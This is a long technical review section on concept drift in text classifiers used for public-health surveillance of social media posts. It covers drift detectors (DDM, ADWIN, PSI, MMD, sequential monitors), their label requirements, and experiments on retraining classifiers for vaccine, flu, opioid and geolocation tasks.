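The death counts also appear to be running 12-month totals, although the posts are counted monthly. The death counts cannot be monthly, because the series has about 47,000 deaths in a single month of 2018, and the same paper gives just over 47,000 opioid deaths for all of 2017. Successive 12-month totals share 11 months of data, so they form a smooth curve that mostly rises. Almost anything else that grew on Reddit in those years would correlate with that curve. The reported significance (P < .001) means little because the points are so far from independent.

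The 12-month total also jumps from 65,811 in September 2020 to 96,118 five months later. That would require about 6,000 more deaths each month than in the same month a year before, which is roughly the monthly number of deaths from all drugs in 2017. The series may have switched from opioid deaths to deaths from all drugs.

The classifier had an accuracy of 0.93, but this was measured on a random split. Before splitting the data, Sidorov and colleagues had balanced the classes by adding paraphrases, made by translating posts into another language and back, so versions of the same post could appear in both the training and test data. They also did not adjust post counts for Reddit's growth, and could not tell which posts came from the United States.

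### Emergency departments during COVID-19

Many health departments use text classifiers to sort emergency visits by the short complaint that staff record on arrival. COVID-19 was an obvious test for these classifiers, but published checks of their accuracy in live use during the pandemic are hard to find. The closest are the Melbourne studies of self-harm notes, in which accuracy fell little, though the researchers ran the classifiers afterwards on stored notes.

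The measured share of flu-like visits could have shifted even if the classifier made no errors and illness did not increase. New York City's system divides flu-like visits by all visits. If 100 of 2,000 visits are flu-like, the share is 5%. If fear of infection then keeps away 40% of the other patients, the same 100 visits make up 8.1%.

In October 2021, the CDC stopped excluding patients with a known cause other than influenza from its definition of influenza-like illness, so that patients with confirmed COVID-19 could count. A classifier that still followed the old definition would have diverged from the official series even if it remained just as accurate by that definition.

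### Several causes, one gap

If the number of posts classified as flu per official flu visit doubles, the ratio alone cannot identify the cause. The language may have drifted, so that the classifier now flags posts by healthy people. The platform may have grown or begun to prompt people to post, or a frightening news story may have led more people to post about flu. More people may also be ill and staying at home, in which case the posts correctly indicate more illness and the clinic figures are too low.

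More data can help distinguish some of the possible causes of a change in the number of flagged posts. Reading a random sample of flagged posts shows whether they still describe illness, and counting posts on unrelated subjects shows whether the platform has grown. Separating the effect of news from that of illness is harder, since epidemics cause news and news sends people to the doctor. A provider can also alter the classifier, as happened in 2022 with Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic comments. Formal monitoring tests can detect a change but cannot identify its cause by themselves.

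### When the data source closes

In the CDC's first flu forecasting contest, six of nine teams used Twitter data, according to Aiello, Renson and Zivich (2020), in *Social Media– and Internet-Based Disease Surveillance for Public Health*. Twitter was popular because anyone could access a random 1% of public tweets. In 2023 the company, soon renamed X, ended free access and began charging prices that few academic groups could afford. Müller and Salathé's vaccine sentiment platform, Crowdbreaks, was built to take posts from other sources too, but it had used only Twitter data.

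For a trend study, losing the source is worse than drift. Retraining cannot extend a series that has no new posts, and moving to another platform changes the writers, style and topics at once, so a jump in the trend at the switch may have nothing to do with health. Losing the source also makes old results harder to check. Twitter's terms generally let researchers share the identifiers of tweets but not their texts, so anyone who wanted to relabel an old collection had to download it again, and some of it was always missing. In Daughton's study, 55 of the 396 account names volunteers supplied did not exist on Twitter when the researchers tried to collect the tweets.

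Reddit tightened its rules in 2023 and cut off most users of Pushshift, an archive of its posts. Sidorov and colleagues collected data up to December 2023 through Pushshift and Reddit's own interface. Late that year, the number of misuse posts stayed high while recorded deaths levelled off. People may have kept talking about opioids, but the change in access a few months earlier could also have affected the counts if it changed how the posts were collected.

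## Tests of methods that detect drift

When there is no official data series to check against, as with attitudes to vaccines, researchers usually propose a drift detector, a statistical rule that raises an alarm when a stream of texts or a classifier's errors on it seem to have changed. Some detectors need correct labels for the texts they check, so the texts must be annotated. Others use only the texts and the classifier's output. These take almost no resources to run, but they cannot detect every kind of drift.

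### DDM: an alarm on the error rate

The drift detection method (DDM), which dates from 2004, treats a classifier like a machine on a production line whose fault rate should stay constant. It works through labelled posts in order. After post number *i* it computes the proportion misclassified so far, pᵢ, and the standard deviation of that proportion,

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i).

It also stores the values of p and s from the point where their sum was lowest, p_min and s_min. The thresholds, which Khan and Sadaoui set out for a successor called RDDM, are

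warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

alarm: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min.

After a warning, the program starts to save incoming posts. If an alarm follows, those posts become training data for a new classifier.

At a true share of 20%, the vaccine classifier, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, misclassifies 8% of posts, half of them false negatives and half false positives. After 1,000 labelled posts, s is 0.86 percentage points, so the warning threshold is 9.7% and the alarm threshold is 10.6%. If sensitivity then falls to 0.60, the error rate rises to 12%, but the running proportion climbs slowly because it still includes the first 1,000 posts. If errors arrive at exactly their expected rate, the warning comes about 300 labelled posts after the change and the alarm about 900 after it. With a stable period of 5,000 posts, the alarm would come about 1,200 labelled posts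 after the change. RDDM shortens this delay by discarding old results.

Like F1, the error rate combines false negatives and false positives, so it is a poor guide to a trend. Suppose sensitivity falls to 0.60 while specificity rises to 1. The error rate stays at 8% and DDM raises no alarm, but the measured share drops from 20% to 12%. If instead the true share doubles to 40% while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the error rate rises to 11%, and DDM can raise an alarm over a real increase in hostile posts. An analyst tracking the trend would do better to run the detector separately on posts that truly belong to the class and on the rest.

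### ADWIN: a window that shrinks after a change

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, appeared in 2007 and needs no fixed starting point. It keeps a window of recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, and repeats the same steps after every new post. It splits the window into an older and a newer part, at each possible place, and compares the two error rates. If they differ by more than a threshold ε at any split, it signals drift and deletes the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing. The threshold is

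ε = √( ln(4W / δ) / (2m) ),

where W is the length of the window, δ is the tolerated chance of a false alarm, and 1/m is the sum of 1/(older length) and 1/(newer length).

The guarantee holds for any pattern of errors, but it requires a very high threshold. With δ at 0.05 and 1,000 labelled posts on each side of the split, the threshold ε is 11 percentage points. To detect the rise in errors from 8% to 12%, ADWIN would need almost 9,000 labelled posts on each side, or almost 18,000 in total. Müller and Salathé labelled 11,893 over their whole study. A lower threshold based on the variance of the errors reduces the number needed to a few thousand on each side.

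### Results on test streams

Researchers usually test detectors on synthetic streams, in which a program generates the items and switches from one rule to another at a known moment. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran three detectors on one such stream with gradual drift, changing only the classifier whose errors the detectors monitored. One detector, CUSUM, adds up the amounts by which recent errors exceed their expected rate and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The combined score in the table, where higher is better, is the average gap between false alarms divided by the average delay in detecting a drift, multiplied by the share of drifts detected.

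| Classifier | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 (40% missed) | 14.2 (60% missed) | 29.6 (70% missed) |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 (20% missed) | 40.4 (40% missed) | 1.1 (40% missed) |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 7.2 (30% missed) | 22.9 (30% missed) | 14.4 (80% missed) |

(Naive Bayes is a simple probabilistic classifier, and a Hoeffding tree is a decision tree that grows as items arrive.)

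DDM ranked first with naive Bayes, despite missing 70% of the drifts, because its false alarms were nearly 240,000 items apart. With the Hoeffding tree, it raised a false alarm every 1,400 items and ranked last. A detector's rank therefore depends partly on how well it suits the classifier and partly on the score used. ADWIN had the lowest combined score in two of the three rows, but in every row it missed the fewest drifts or tied for the fewest.

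In their main benchmark, Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors, all with default settings, on the errors of a simple reference classifier, in nine configurations and on 16 synthetic and real streams. The detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift, because gradual drift causes no sudden jump in errors.

Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 methods by the AUC of a classifier that retrains after each alarm. Six detectors that compare windows of data, including ADWIN, all gave an average AUC of 0.60 or 0.61 with a Hoeffding tree on streams with abrupt drift. The retrained classifiers scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on two of the three synthetic sources, which is close to guessing, so the comparison could hardly have distinguished good detectors from bad ones. A detector based on Fisher's exact test did best of its group on abrupt synthetic drift and worst on the two real streams.

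Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, object to this kind of measure because it mixes the quality of the detector with the classifier's ability to adapt. They took seven real data streams, shuffled each one to remove any existing drift, and then inserted a change at a random point. They changed how common the classes were, swapped class labels, permuted features or filtered them, and tested abrupt and gradual versions of each change. Of 14 detectors, SEED, STEPD and ABCD consistently did better than the rest. Tuning a detector's settings on six of the datasets gave better results on the seventh than the default settings did.

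That result is the best evidence that one detector generally works better than the others, though it comes from only one way of inserting drift. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, cites an earlier benchmark of more than 2,700 configurations in which no detector performed best across all types and speeds of drift. Anyone choosing a detector for a health stream would need to know in advance what kind of drift to expect.

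### Comparing the texts themselves

Without labels, an analyst can still use a two-sample test to check whether this month's posts come from the same distribution as last year's. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes how the best known of these tests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, works on a stream. The analyst collects an old window and a new one and, for one numerical feature at a time, computes the proportion of items in each window that fall below each possible value. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two windows' proportions at any value. When there is no drift and the samples are large, the distribution of this statistic doesn't depend on the distribution of the data, so the analyst can convert the statistic directly into a p-value.

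To prepare texts for statistical tests, a language model can turn each post into an embedding of, say, 1,024 numbers, as Müller and Salathé did for their informal comparison of training windows. Running one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per number at the 5% level would give about 51 false alarms per comparison, so the analyst has to require a much smaller p-value or first compress the embedding to a few dimensions.

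The other common choice, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), handles the whole embedding at once. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two posts are, and computes

MMD² = average similarity within the old window + average similarity within the new window − 2 × average similarity between the windows.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero when two windows of posts come from the same distribution, because posts then resemble those in the other window as much as those in their own. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) applies MMD and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to documents. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), Dolin, Li and colleagues recommend MMD for data with many dimensions, but warn that it depends on the choice of kernel and that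 tests lose power as dimensions are added.

A more intuitive method, D3, trains a second classifier to tell old items from recent ones. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell them apart, and an AUC above a chosen limit counts as drift. For text, the analyst can then check which words the classifier used to identify recent posts.

On a stream of posts about vaccines, these tests would probably raise an alarm nearly every month. A new trial, a new minister or a new brand name makes April's posts easy to distinguish from March's, whether or not the classifier still works. The result also depends on which windows are compared. In any stream that mentions flu, December looks like drift when compared with July but may not when compared with the previous December. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that drift detection is an ill-posed problem.

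### Comparing the classifier's outputs

The cheapest monitor ignores the texts and compares the shares of posts that the classifier puts in each class. Industry mostly uses the population stability index (PSI),

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

with a sum over the classes. By custom, a value under 0.10 means little change and one of 0.25 or more calls for action. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that these limits have no statistical justification, since the error rates they imply depend on the number of classes and the sample sizes. The proper test, which Ba takes from work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, multiplies PSI by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the numbers of posts in the two periods, and compares the product with a chi-square distribution. With two classes, the limit at the 5% level is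 3.84.

In the vaccine example, when sensitivity falls to 0.60 and opinion does not change, the measured share falls by a fifth, from 20% to 16%. PSI is only 0.011, well within the "little change" band, but with 10,000 posts in each period the proper statistic is 54, far larger than chance would plausibly produce. In small samples, PSI can signal drift when there is none. With five classes and 50 posts per period, it would exceed 0.10 by chance about 64% of the time.

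The chi-square test assumes independent posts, and a single widely retweeted message could set off the alarm, so duplicates have to go first.

Even a perfect test on the outputs fails in the harder version of the example, where the true share rises from 20% to 28% while sensitivity falls to 0.60. The measured share moves only from 20.0% to 20.4%. PSI is 0.0001, and with 10,000 posts a month the statistic is 0.5, far below the limit. To detect this difference with 80% power, the analyst would need about 158,000 posts in each month, and would then find a rise of 0.4 points when the real rise was 8. A test on the embeddings might do better, because new slang changes the texts, but it would show only that something had changed.

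### Why some real drift is undetectable without labels

If the same texts keep arriving in the same proportions and only their meaning changes, provably no detector that works without labels can do better than chance.

Let D be any detector that receives a sequence of texts x₁, …, xₙ and either raises an alarm or does not. It may also use the classifier's outputs, but these are computed from the texts and add no information. If the texts are independent draws, the chance of an alarm is

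P(alarm) = Σ P(x₁) × … × P(xₙ),

with a sum over all the sequences for which D raises an alarm. P(label | text) does not appear in the formula. Real drift with a fixed P(text) therefore leaves the chance of an alarm exactly where it was, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the drift 5% of the time. The same argument works for dependent texts if the probability of the whole sequence replaces the product.

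For example, suppose 5% of posts say "I'm done with vaccines". In one year, 80% of those writers mean that they refuse further doses. Two years later, only 20% do, and the rest mean that they have completed the course. The true share of hostile posts has fallen by three percentage points, but the measured share and every other statistic computed from the texts are unchanged.

Solozobov found the same pattern in an experiment on about 590,000 card transactions with artificially inserted drift. A set of label-free indicators detected every case in which the features changed, whether or not their meaning also changed, but none in which only the meaning changed. Fraudsters can deliberately cause this second kind of drift by imitating ordinary customers. It is probably rare in health text, because new meanings tend to arrive with new words and topics, but the part of a change that affects the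 trend can still be the part that label-free indicators miss.

Some software is meant to estimate a classifier's accuracy from its own confidence, without labels. If the classifier assigns its chosen label a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 posts, about 90 of those labels should be correct. This holds only while the probabilities are accurate, and drift makes them inaccurate. Solozobov notes that such estimates tend to be too optimistic just when they are needed.

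### Detecting an outbreak from classifier scores

Detecting drift without labels works much better if one can assume label shift, meaning that the class becomes more or less common but its members look the same. Evans and G'Sell (2024), in *Sequential label shift detection in classification data*, used this assumption to detect dengue outbreaks. Their classifier uses clinical measurements such as temperature and white blood cell count rather than text, but the detector needs only the classifier's output, so it would work the same way on scores for posts.

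The method is a CUSUM. For each new patient, it computes how much more likely the patient's data would be in an outbreak than in normal times. Under label shift, this ratio depends only on the classifier's predicted probability of dengue:

ratio = a × probability + b,

where b = (1 − new share) / (1 − old share) and a = (new share / old share) − b.

If dengue accounts for 30% of tested patients in normal times and 68% in an outbreak, a is 1.81 and b is 0.46. A patient with a predicted probability of 0.90 has a ratio of 2.09, one with 0.05 has a ratio of 0.55, and one with exactly 0.30 has a ratio of 1. The detector multiplies the ratios as patients arrive and raises an alarm when the product passes a limit. Whenever the product drops below 1, the detector resets it to 1, so a long quiet spell does not delay the response to an outbreak.

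Evans and G'Sell had records of 5,720 feverish patients aged 15 or under from three Vietnamese hospitals, each with a reliable dengue test result. They trained a classifier on 1,000 patients and reached an AUC of about 0.8. They used the remaining 4,720 to build artificial sequences in which the share with dengue jumped from 30% to 68%, equivalent to a fivefold increase in dengue in the population. They set every detector to give a false alarm once per 500 patients on average, so that their detection delays could be compared.

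| What the detector uses | Average number of patients before the alarm |
|---|---|
| True dengue status | 11.7 |
| Rapid antigen test | 19.5 |
| Classifier's probability, outbreak share assumed between 60% and 80% | 25.6 |
| Classifier's probability, outbreak share known | 26.3 |
| Classifier's yes or no, at a threshold of 0.33 | 30.5 |
| Classifier's probability, general test for any change | 36.2 |
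| Classifier's yes or no, at a threshold of 0.5 | 41.2 |

A mediocre classifier detected the outbreak after about 26 patients, only seven more than the rapid test. Not knowing the size of the outbreak did not lengthen the delay, at least when the guessed range contained the true value. Converting the probabilities to yes-or-no labels lengthened the delay, and a poor threshold lengthened it further. Delays were longer for every method when the share rose gradually over 100 patients.

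However, the method can be much slower when the label shift assumption fails. In separate simulations with synthetic data, the share rose from 40% to 70%, and the method needed about 29 observations to detect the change when label shift held. It needed 70 when the two classes also moved somewhat closer together, and 541 when they changed places, which is longer than the average wait for a false alarm when nothing has changed. The general test needed 177 observations when the classes changed places.

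For a trend built from posts, the more serious difficulty is that an alarm can reflect either a real increase in cases or a drop in the classifier's accuracy. Surveillance is meant to find real increases, and the method detects them well. But suppose the true share of hostile posts stays at 20% and specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.87. The classifier then flags 26.4% of posts, the same share it would flag if the true share had risen to 28.5% and its accuracy had not changed. A detector that assumes label shift will report an increase in hostile posts in both cases.

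### Checking every week without false alarms

Monitoring teams test their data repeatedly, which ordinary tests do not account for. A test at the 5% level, repeated every week on a stream that never changes, has a 93% chance of giving at least one false alarm within a year. Confidence sequences, which Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) explain in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, control this risk. A normal 95% confidence interval is valid at one sample size, fixed beforehand. A confidence sequence gives an interval after each batch, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value at the same time. The analyst can therefore check after every batch indefinitely while the total risk of a false alarm stays at 5%, but the intervals have to be wider.

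Dolin and colleagues separate two hypotheses that monitoring systems often confuse. The first is that the data have the same distribution as before, which is nearly always false in a stream of health posts. The second is that the classifier's performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance the user has chosen. A monitor can test this second hypothesis, and users need to act only if it is violated. Dolin and colleagues also cite a review that found that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

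Testing performance takes labels, and the newest methods try to make a few of them go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitor a model's risk, meaning its average loss, for instance its error rate. A second model, which may be a large language model, labels many items cheaply. People label a few. The estimate of the risk at each step is

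average loss by the second model's labels, on the many items

\+ (average loss by human labels − average loss by the second model's labels), on the few items.

The second line removes the second model's average bias, whatever its quality. The method averages these estimates since the start of monitoring and computes a lower confidence limit that is valid at all times. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds the upper limit of the original risk plus the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever raising an alarm while the average risk stays within the tolerance is below a level the user sets, with no assumption about the kind of drift or the second model. (The same correction can estimate the share of posts in a class, a use that belongs with methods for correcting trends.)

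Tests of one drift-detection method used one human label and 15 unlabelled items per step. In the first experiment, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and its average risk rose above the tolerated level at step 600.

| Task | Risk passes the limit | Alarm, human labels and second model | Alarm, human labels only | Alarm, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 600 | about 760 | about 800 | none |
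| Language model answering questions | 280 | about 500 | about 530 | not reported |

The second model therefore gave a useful but modest reduction in delay, of 40 steps out of 200 in one case and 30 out of 250 in the other. Better second models reduced it more. On the question-answering task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. These runs allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which a health department is unlikely to accept, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay. As in DDM, averaging since the start also dilutes a late change.

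Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, reach a similar result by a kind of betting. Their monitor starts with one unit of money and bets, item by item, that the error rate is above the tolerated limit. If the error rate is within the limit, the bets make no money on average, so the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm at the 5% level whenever the total reaches 20. They tested this on a model that predicts forest type from mapping data, with human labels for about 0.5% of items and a tolerance of five percentage points. When they gradually corrupted the labels to imitate drift, the method raised an alarm much sooner than one that used the same labels alone.

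In that experiment, Csillag and colleagues also tested a version that filled in the missing labels with a model's predictions and applied no correction. It raised the earliest alarm, with great confidence, before the error rate had reached the limit. This result is a reason for caution about using a language model to check another classifier.

Some of the questions in the language-model test by Zhang and colleagues were medical, but neither group used health posts or monitored the difference between false alarms and misses, which distorts a trend. An analyst could monitor this difference by using it as the loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and running one monitor for each direction of bias.

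### What the labels cost

The number of labels that a monitor needs follows from a standard calculation. To compare a proportion between two periods with a 5% test and 80% power, an analyst needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

items in each period. For a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 this gives 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80. Only texts that truly belong to the class count towards this number. If the class makes up 20% of posts, 80 true positives take 400 random posts. At 28% they take just under 300.

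| Change to detect | Texts needed per period | Random posts if the true share is 20% | Random posts if the true share is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.80 to 0.60 | 80 in the class | 400 | 4,000 |
| Sensitivity 0.80 to 0.70 | 290 in the class | 1,450 | 14,500 |
| Specificity 0.95 to 0.87 | 200 outside the class | 250 | 200 |
| Specificity 0.95 to 0.93 | 2,200 outside the class | 2,800 | 2,300 |

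Detecting the fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.93 in the last row takes 2,300 labelled posts per period. In the earlier arithmetic, that fall raised the measured share of a rare (2%) class by nearly a third.

Most vaccine studies could label 400 posts every three months, which is less than half the number Müller and Salathé labelled. But Müller and Salathé's evaluation samples had only about 27 negative tweets each. A single comparison of two samples of that size would detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 only about 38% of the time.

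The required sample is smaller if a large validation study has already established the old sensitivity as 0.80. The new period then needs only about 36 truly positive posts, or a sample of 180 if 20% of posts are positive. Repeated checks require larger samples. With twelve quarterly comparisons and a joint false-alarm rate of 5%, each comparison needs about 140 truly positive posts, or a sample of 690.

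Reading only the posts that the classifier flagged does not reduce the work of detecting drift. When sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60 at a constant true share of 20%, the precision of the flagged posts falls only from 80% to 75%, because most of the added errors are among the posts that the classifier did not flag. Detecting this drop takes about 1,100 flagged posts per period, almost three times as many posts as a random sample of the whole stream would need. A change in the true share would also change precision, so a drop in precision would not by itself show that sensitivity had fallen.

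### What synthetic streams cannot show about health text

The benchmarks differ from health surveillance in ways that mostly favour the detectors. In a typical test, the correct label follows immediately after each prediction. Annotators of health posts may deliver labels weeks or months later, a gap that Solozobov calls the blind period. If a detector needs 900 labels after a change and the team buys 400 a quarter, it would raise the alarm more than half a year after the change, plus the annotators' delay.

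The inserted drifts are also often crude. Swapping two class labels is a far larger change than a new piece of slang, and a detector that finds the swap quickly may never find the slang. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle a real stream, which is a sensible way to make sure that the inserted drift is the only one. But shuffling also removes seasons, news cycles and bursts of copied posts, which are likely to cause most false alarms in practice. A false-alarm rate from a shuffled stream is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in a flu stream in the first week of December.

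Tests on real data streams would settle these questions if the timing of drift were known, but almost no text datasets record it. Even the dengue study, the closest to a health application, had to simulate its outbreak from a fixed group of patients.

Müller and Salathé's published labels allow a partial test because they cover the abrupt loss of accuracy in January 2020. Researchers could run DDM, the embedding tests and the sequential monitors on data from that month and the two years before it, and record which raised an alarm that month and how often each had done so earlier. Almost all of the loss was on negative tweets, the smallest class, so a monitor of the overall error rate might well have missed it.

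## Experiments on updating the classifier

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the classifier on newer texts. Experiments differ in which old texts they keep and how many new labels they add, if any.

### Three ways to reuse old labels

Suppose a team labels 400 tweets every quarter and has 3,200 after two years. With a sliding window, it trains only on the latest batches, say the last four, and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. Müller and Salathé retrained their vaccine models this way every 90 days. With incremental training, the team trains on all 3,200 tweets. With an ensemble, it trains a separate classifier on each of the eight batches and combines their votes on every new tweet.

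The best way to update the classifier depends on the kind of drift. Under covariate shift or label shift, an old tweet's label is usually still correct, so a sliding window discards useful training examples. After real drift, old tweets train the classifier on labels that are now wrong, so removing them helps.

Teams can update a classifier on a schedule or in response to a trigger, such as a drift detector's alarm. Triggered updates need fewer labels when there is little drift, but they depend on the detector's accuracy. *Addressing Event-Driven Concept Drift in Twitter Stream* (Bechini, Bondielli and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier sentiment classifier that discarded old data faster whenever the vocabulary of incoming tweets changed, but did no better than a version without change detection.

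### Hashtags with artificial dates

Costa, Silva and colleagues (2014) made an early comparison of the three schemes in *Concept Drift Awareness in Twitter Streams*. They collected tweets with ten hashtags, removed the hashtag from each tweet, and trained a classifier to guess it from the remaining words. They gave the tweets artificial dates in 24 successive windows to control how often each hashtag appeared. For example, "#bradpitt" appeared in only three windows, while "#twitter" rose from 0 to 60 tweets per window. After each window they retrained the classifier and tested it on the next one.

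Incremental training had an average F1 of 76%, compared with 60% for the ensemble and 52% for a classifier trained only on the latest window. It did best on every hashtag except "#bradpitt", where the ensemble scored slightly higher.

The design favoured incremental training. All the tweets dated from the same 13 days of October 2013, so the words used with each hashtag hardly changed. The drift was therefore almost pure label shift, and old examples could not become misleading. Incremental training also had far more data, because all the windows together held 5,700 tweets and a single window held about 240. Bechini and colleagues doubt that results from artificial drift carry over to real streams.

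The ensemble did worse than the latest window alone on the two hashtags that became steadily more common (31% against 41% for "#twitter"). Its older members were trained on few or no examples of the growing class but still had equal votes. Health departments often want to detect this kind of class, such as reports of a new side effect.

Costa and colleagues worried about the storage needed to keep all past tweets. Garcia and colleagues note that methods for text streams normally have to learn from each text once and then discard it. But a health team with a few thousand labelled posts can easily keep them all.

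### Italian vaccine tweets, with two answers

*Monitoring the Public Opinion about the Vaccination Topic from Tweets Analysis* (D'Andrea, Ducange and colleagues, 2019), the Italian study that Müller and Salathé contrasted with their own, tested incremental training on real drift. Its training tweets span five months, but the monitoring covered 112,397 tweets over ten months, from September 2016 to June 2017. For each of seven news events that caused a peak in tweets, the researchers labelled about 60 more tweets, aiming for 20 each in favour of vaccination, against it and neutral. They compared a frozen classifier with one retrained before each event, adding the tweets labelled for earlier events.

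Average accuracy was 62.6% for the frozen classifier and 63.9% for the retrained one. The retrained classifier did better on two events, the same on three and worse on the last two. D'Andrea and colleagues concluded that drift had not particularly affected their system. One of the three ties was inevitable, because there were no new labels before the first event. For the May event, the published percentages imply that the two classifiers were tested on different samples, of 73 and 60 tweets. Excluding these two events, the retrained classifier labelled 220 of 336 tweets correctly and the frozen one 212, a difference far too small to show whether retraining works.

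The researchers suggest two reasons for the small gain. They had few new labels, and accuracy seemed to depend on words specific to some events, so training on tweets about a measles death may do little to help a classifier label tweets about a dispute over school rules. A third reason is that at least three of the seven events fell within the period of the original training data, so the frozen classifier's training data were still current for those events.

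Bechini and colleagues, largely the same group, later extended the data to September 2019, with 19 events and about 70 labelled tweets per event. The frozen classifier now did worst, most clearly from the tenth event on. Incremental training and an ensemble of recent classifiers did about equally well. On four events, all the methods scored only about 50%.

The best method weighted old tweets by subject instead of age. For each new event, it took 2,000 unlabelled tweets and found the five most similar labelled tweets for each. Past events whose tweets were matched often, relative to how many labelled tweets they had, got more weight in the next round of training. This suits recurring drift, since an argument about compulsory vaccination can return after a year. However, the method beat plain incremental training by only a little more than one percentage point, or roughly 15 of some 1,300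 test tweets.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of newer training data from that of more training data. By the last event, the retrained classifier had learned from nearly 2,000 tweets and the frozen one from 693, so the extra examples may explain part of the retrained classifier's lead. Müller and Salathé avoided this problem by using training sets of equal size.

### Recovery with plentiful labels

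Retraining worked much better in *Geolocation for Twitter* (Dredze, Osborne and Kambadur, 2016), which predicted the city a tweet was sent from. Disease trackers use such predictions to assign posts to regions. The phone's coordinates gave the correct city, so no one had to label tweets by hand, and the classifier trained on 258 million tweets from January 2012 to March 2015.

The classifier's accuracy was 33.0% on held-out tweets from the same period, which is high for a choice among almost 3,000 cities. It fell to 28.8% in the first week after the training period and averaged 26.6% over the following six months. The main cause seems to have been new users. On tweets from people who were not in the training data, accuracy was only 18.6%, below the 21.1% of a simple rule that looked for city names in the tweet and the user's profile. Reposted tweets, which had inflated the earlier score,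 also became rarer.

Dredze and colleagues then let the classifier keep learning from 1% of new geocoded tweets. Accuracy quickly returned to its original level and sometimes exceeded it. A new classifier trained only on this 1% caught up with the frozen one within 20 days.

Although small as a proportion, the sample contained between half a million and five million labelled tweets over six months, depending on how one reads the description. Espinosa and Salathé paid crowd workers $0.04 per label and had at least three people label each tweet. At that rate, labelling half a million tweets would cost at least $60,000. The experiment shows that a classifier can recover quickly when current labels are plentiful, but they rarely are for health posts.

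The update method also matters. An ordinary word-counting classifier has a fixed vocabulary and ignores a new hashtag until somebody rebuilds the word list, so Bechini and colleagues retrained theirs from scratch at each event. Dredze and colleagues instead used hashing, which assigns any word, old or new, to a numbered slot.

### Further pretraining on recent text

BERT is pretrained on general English text by predicting hidden words. Researchers can continue this pretraining on recent posts about the subject, which exposes the model to new words before it is trained on labelled examples. The posts need no labels, so continued pretraining is a tempting substitute for new labelled examples.

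*Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification* (Röttger and Pierrehumbert, 2021) tested further pretraining of BERT on Reddit comments from March 2017 to February 2020. Each round of pretraining used a million comments from two news forums, taken either from a single month or from all 36 months. The classifier then predicted which of five political forums a comment came from. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the 36 monthly test sets. Guessing would score 20.

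| Further pretraining | Labelled comments | 2,000 labels | 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | From all months | 36.0 | 43.2 |
| News from all months | From all months | 39.1 | 43.8 |
| News from the test month | From all months | 39.0 | 43.8 |
| None | From the test month | 37.6 | 45.4 |
| News from all months | From the test month | 40.2 | 46.0 |
| News from the test month | From the test month | 40.4 | 46.1 |

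Further pretraining helped, especially when labels were scarce, but recent and older text worked equally well. Current labels, however, did improve the score, by about two points with 20,000 labels, regardless of the pretraining.

Röttger and Pierrehumbert looked for the reason in the words that the updated models had learned to predict better. Many were names in the news, such as "Kavanaugh" during his US Supreme Court nomination. All five forums discussed him, so his name did not help to tell them apart. Similarly, learning the brand name of a new vaccine does not help a model classify a tweet that mentions it as friendly or hostile. The researchers expect recent text to help more when an event matters mainly to one class. In health data, a useful new word might be the name of a drug that only patients discuss.

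The figures for current labels are optimistic for live surveillance, because the labels came from the same month as the test comments. Without further pretraining, a classifier trained on one month's comments had a macro-F1 5.1% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on comments from all months when both were tested on that month, but only 1.1% higher when they were tested on the next month. The all-months classifier also had an unrealistic advantage, because some of its training comments were newer than the test comments.

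Adaptation without new labels gave a more hopeful result on clinical notes. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (Liu, Han and Huang, 2026) tests classifiers that assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries from 2008 to 2019. Its method picks out later notes that are unfamiliar to the old classifier and finds the three most similar old notes for each. It then replaces medical terms in those old notes with synonyms from a thesaurus and retrains the classifier on the result. On later notes, macro-F1 rose from 40.7 to 52.1. Of four other methods that use no new labels, only one clearly improved on the old classifier, and one lowered macro-F1 to 28.0.

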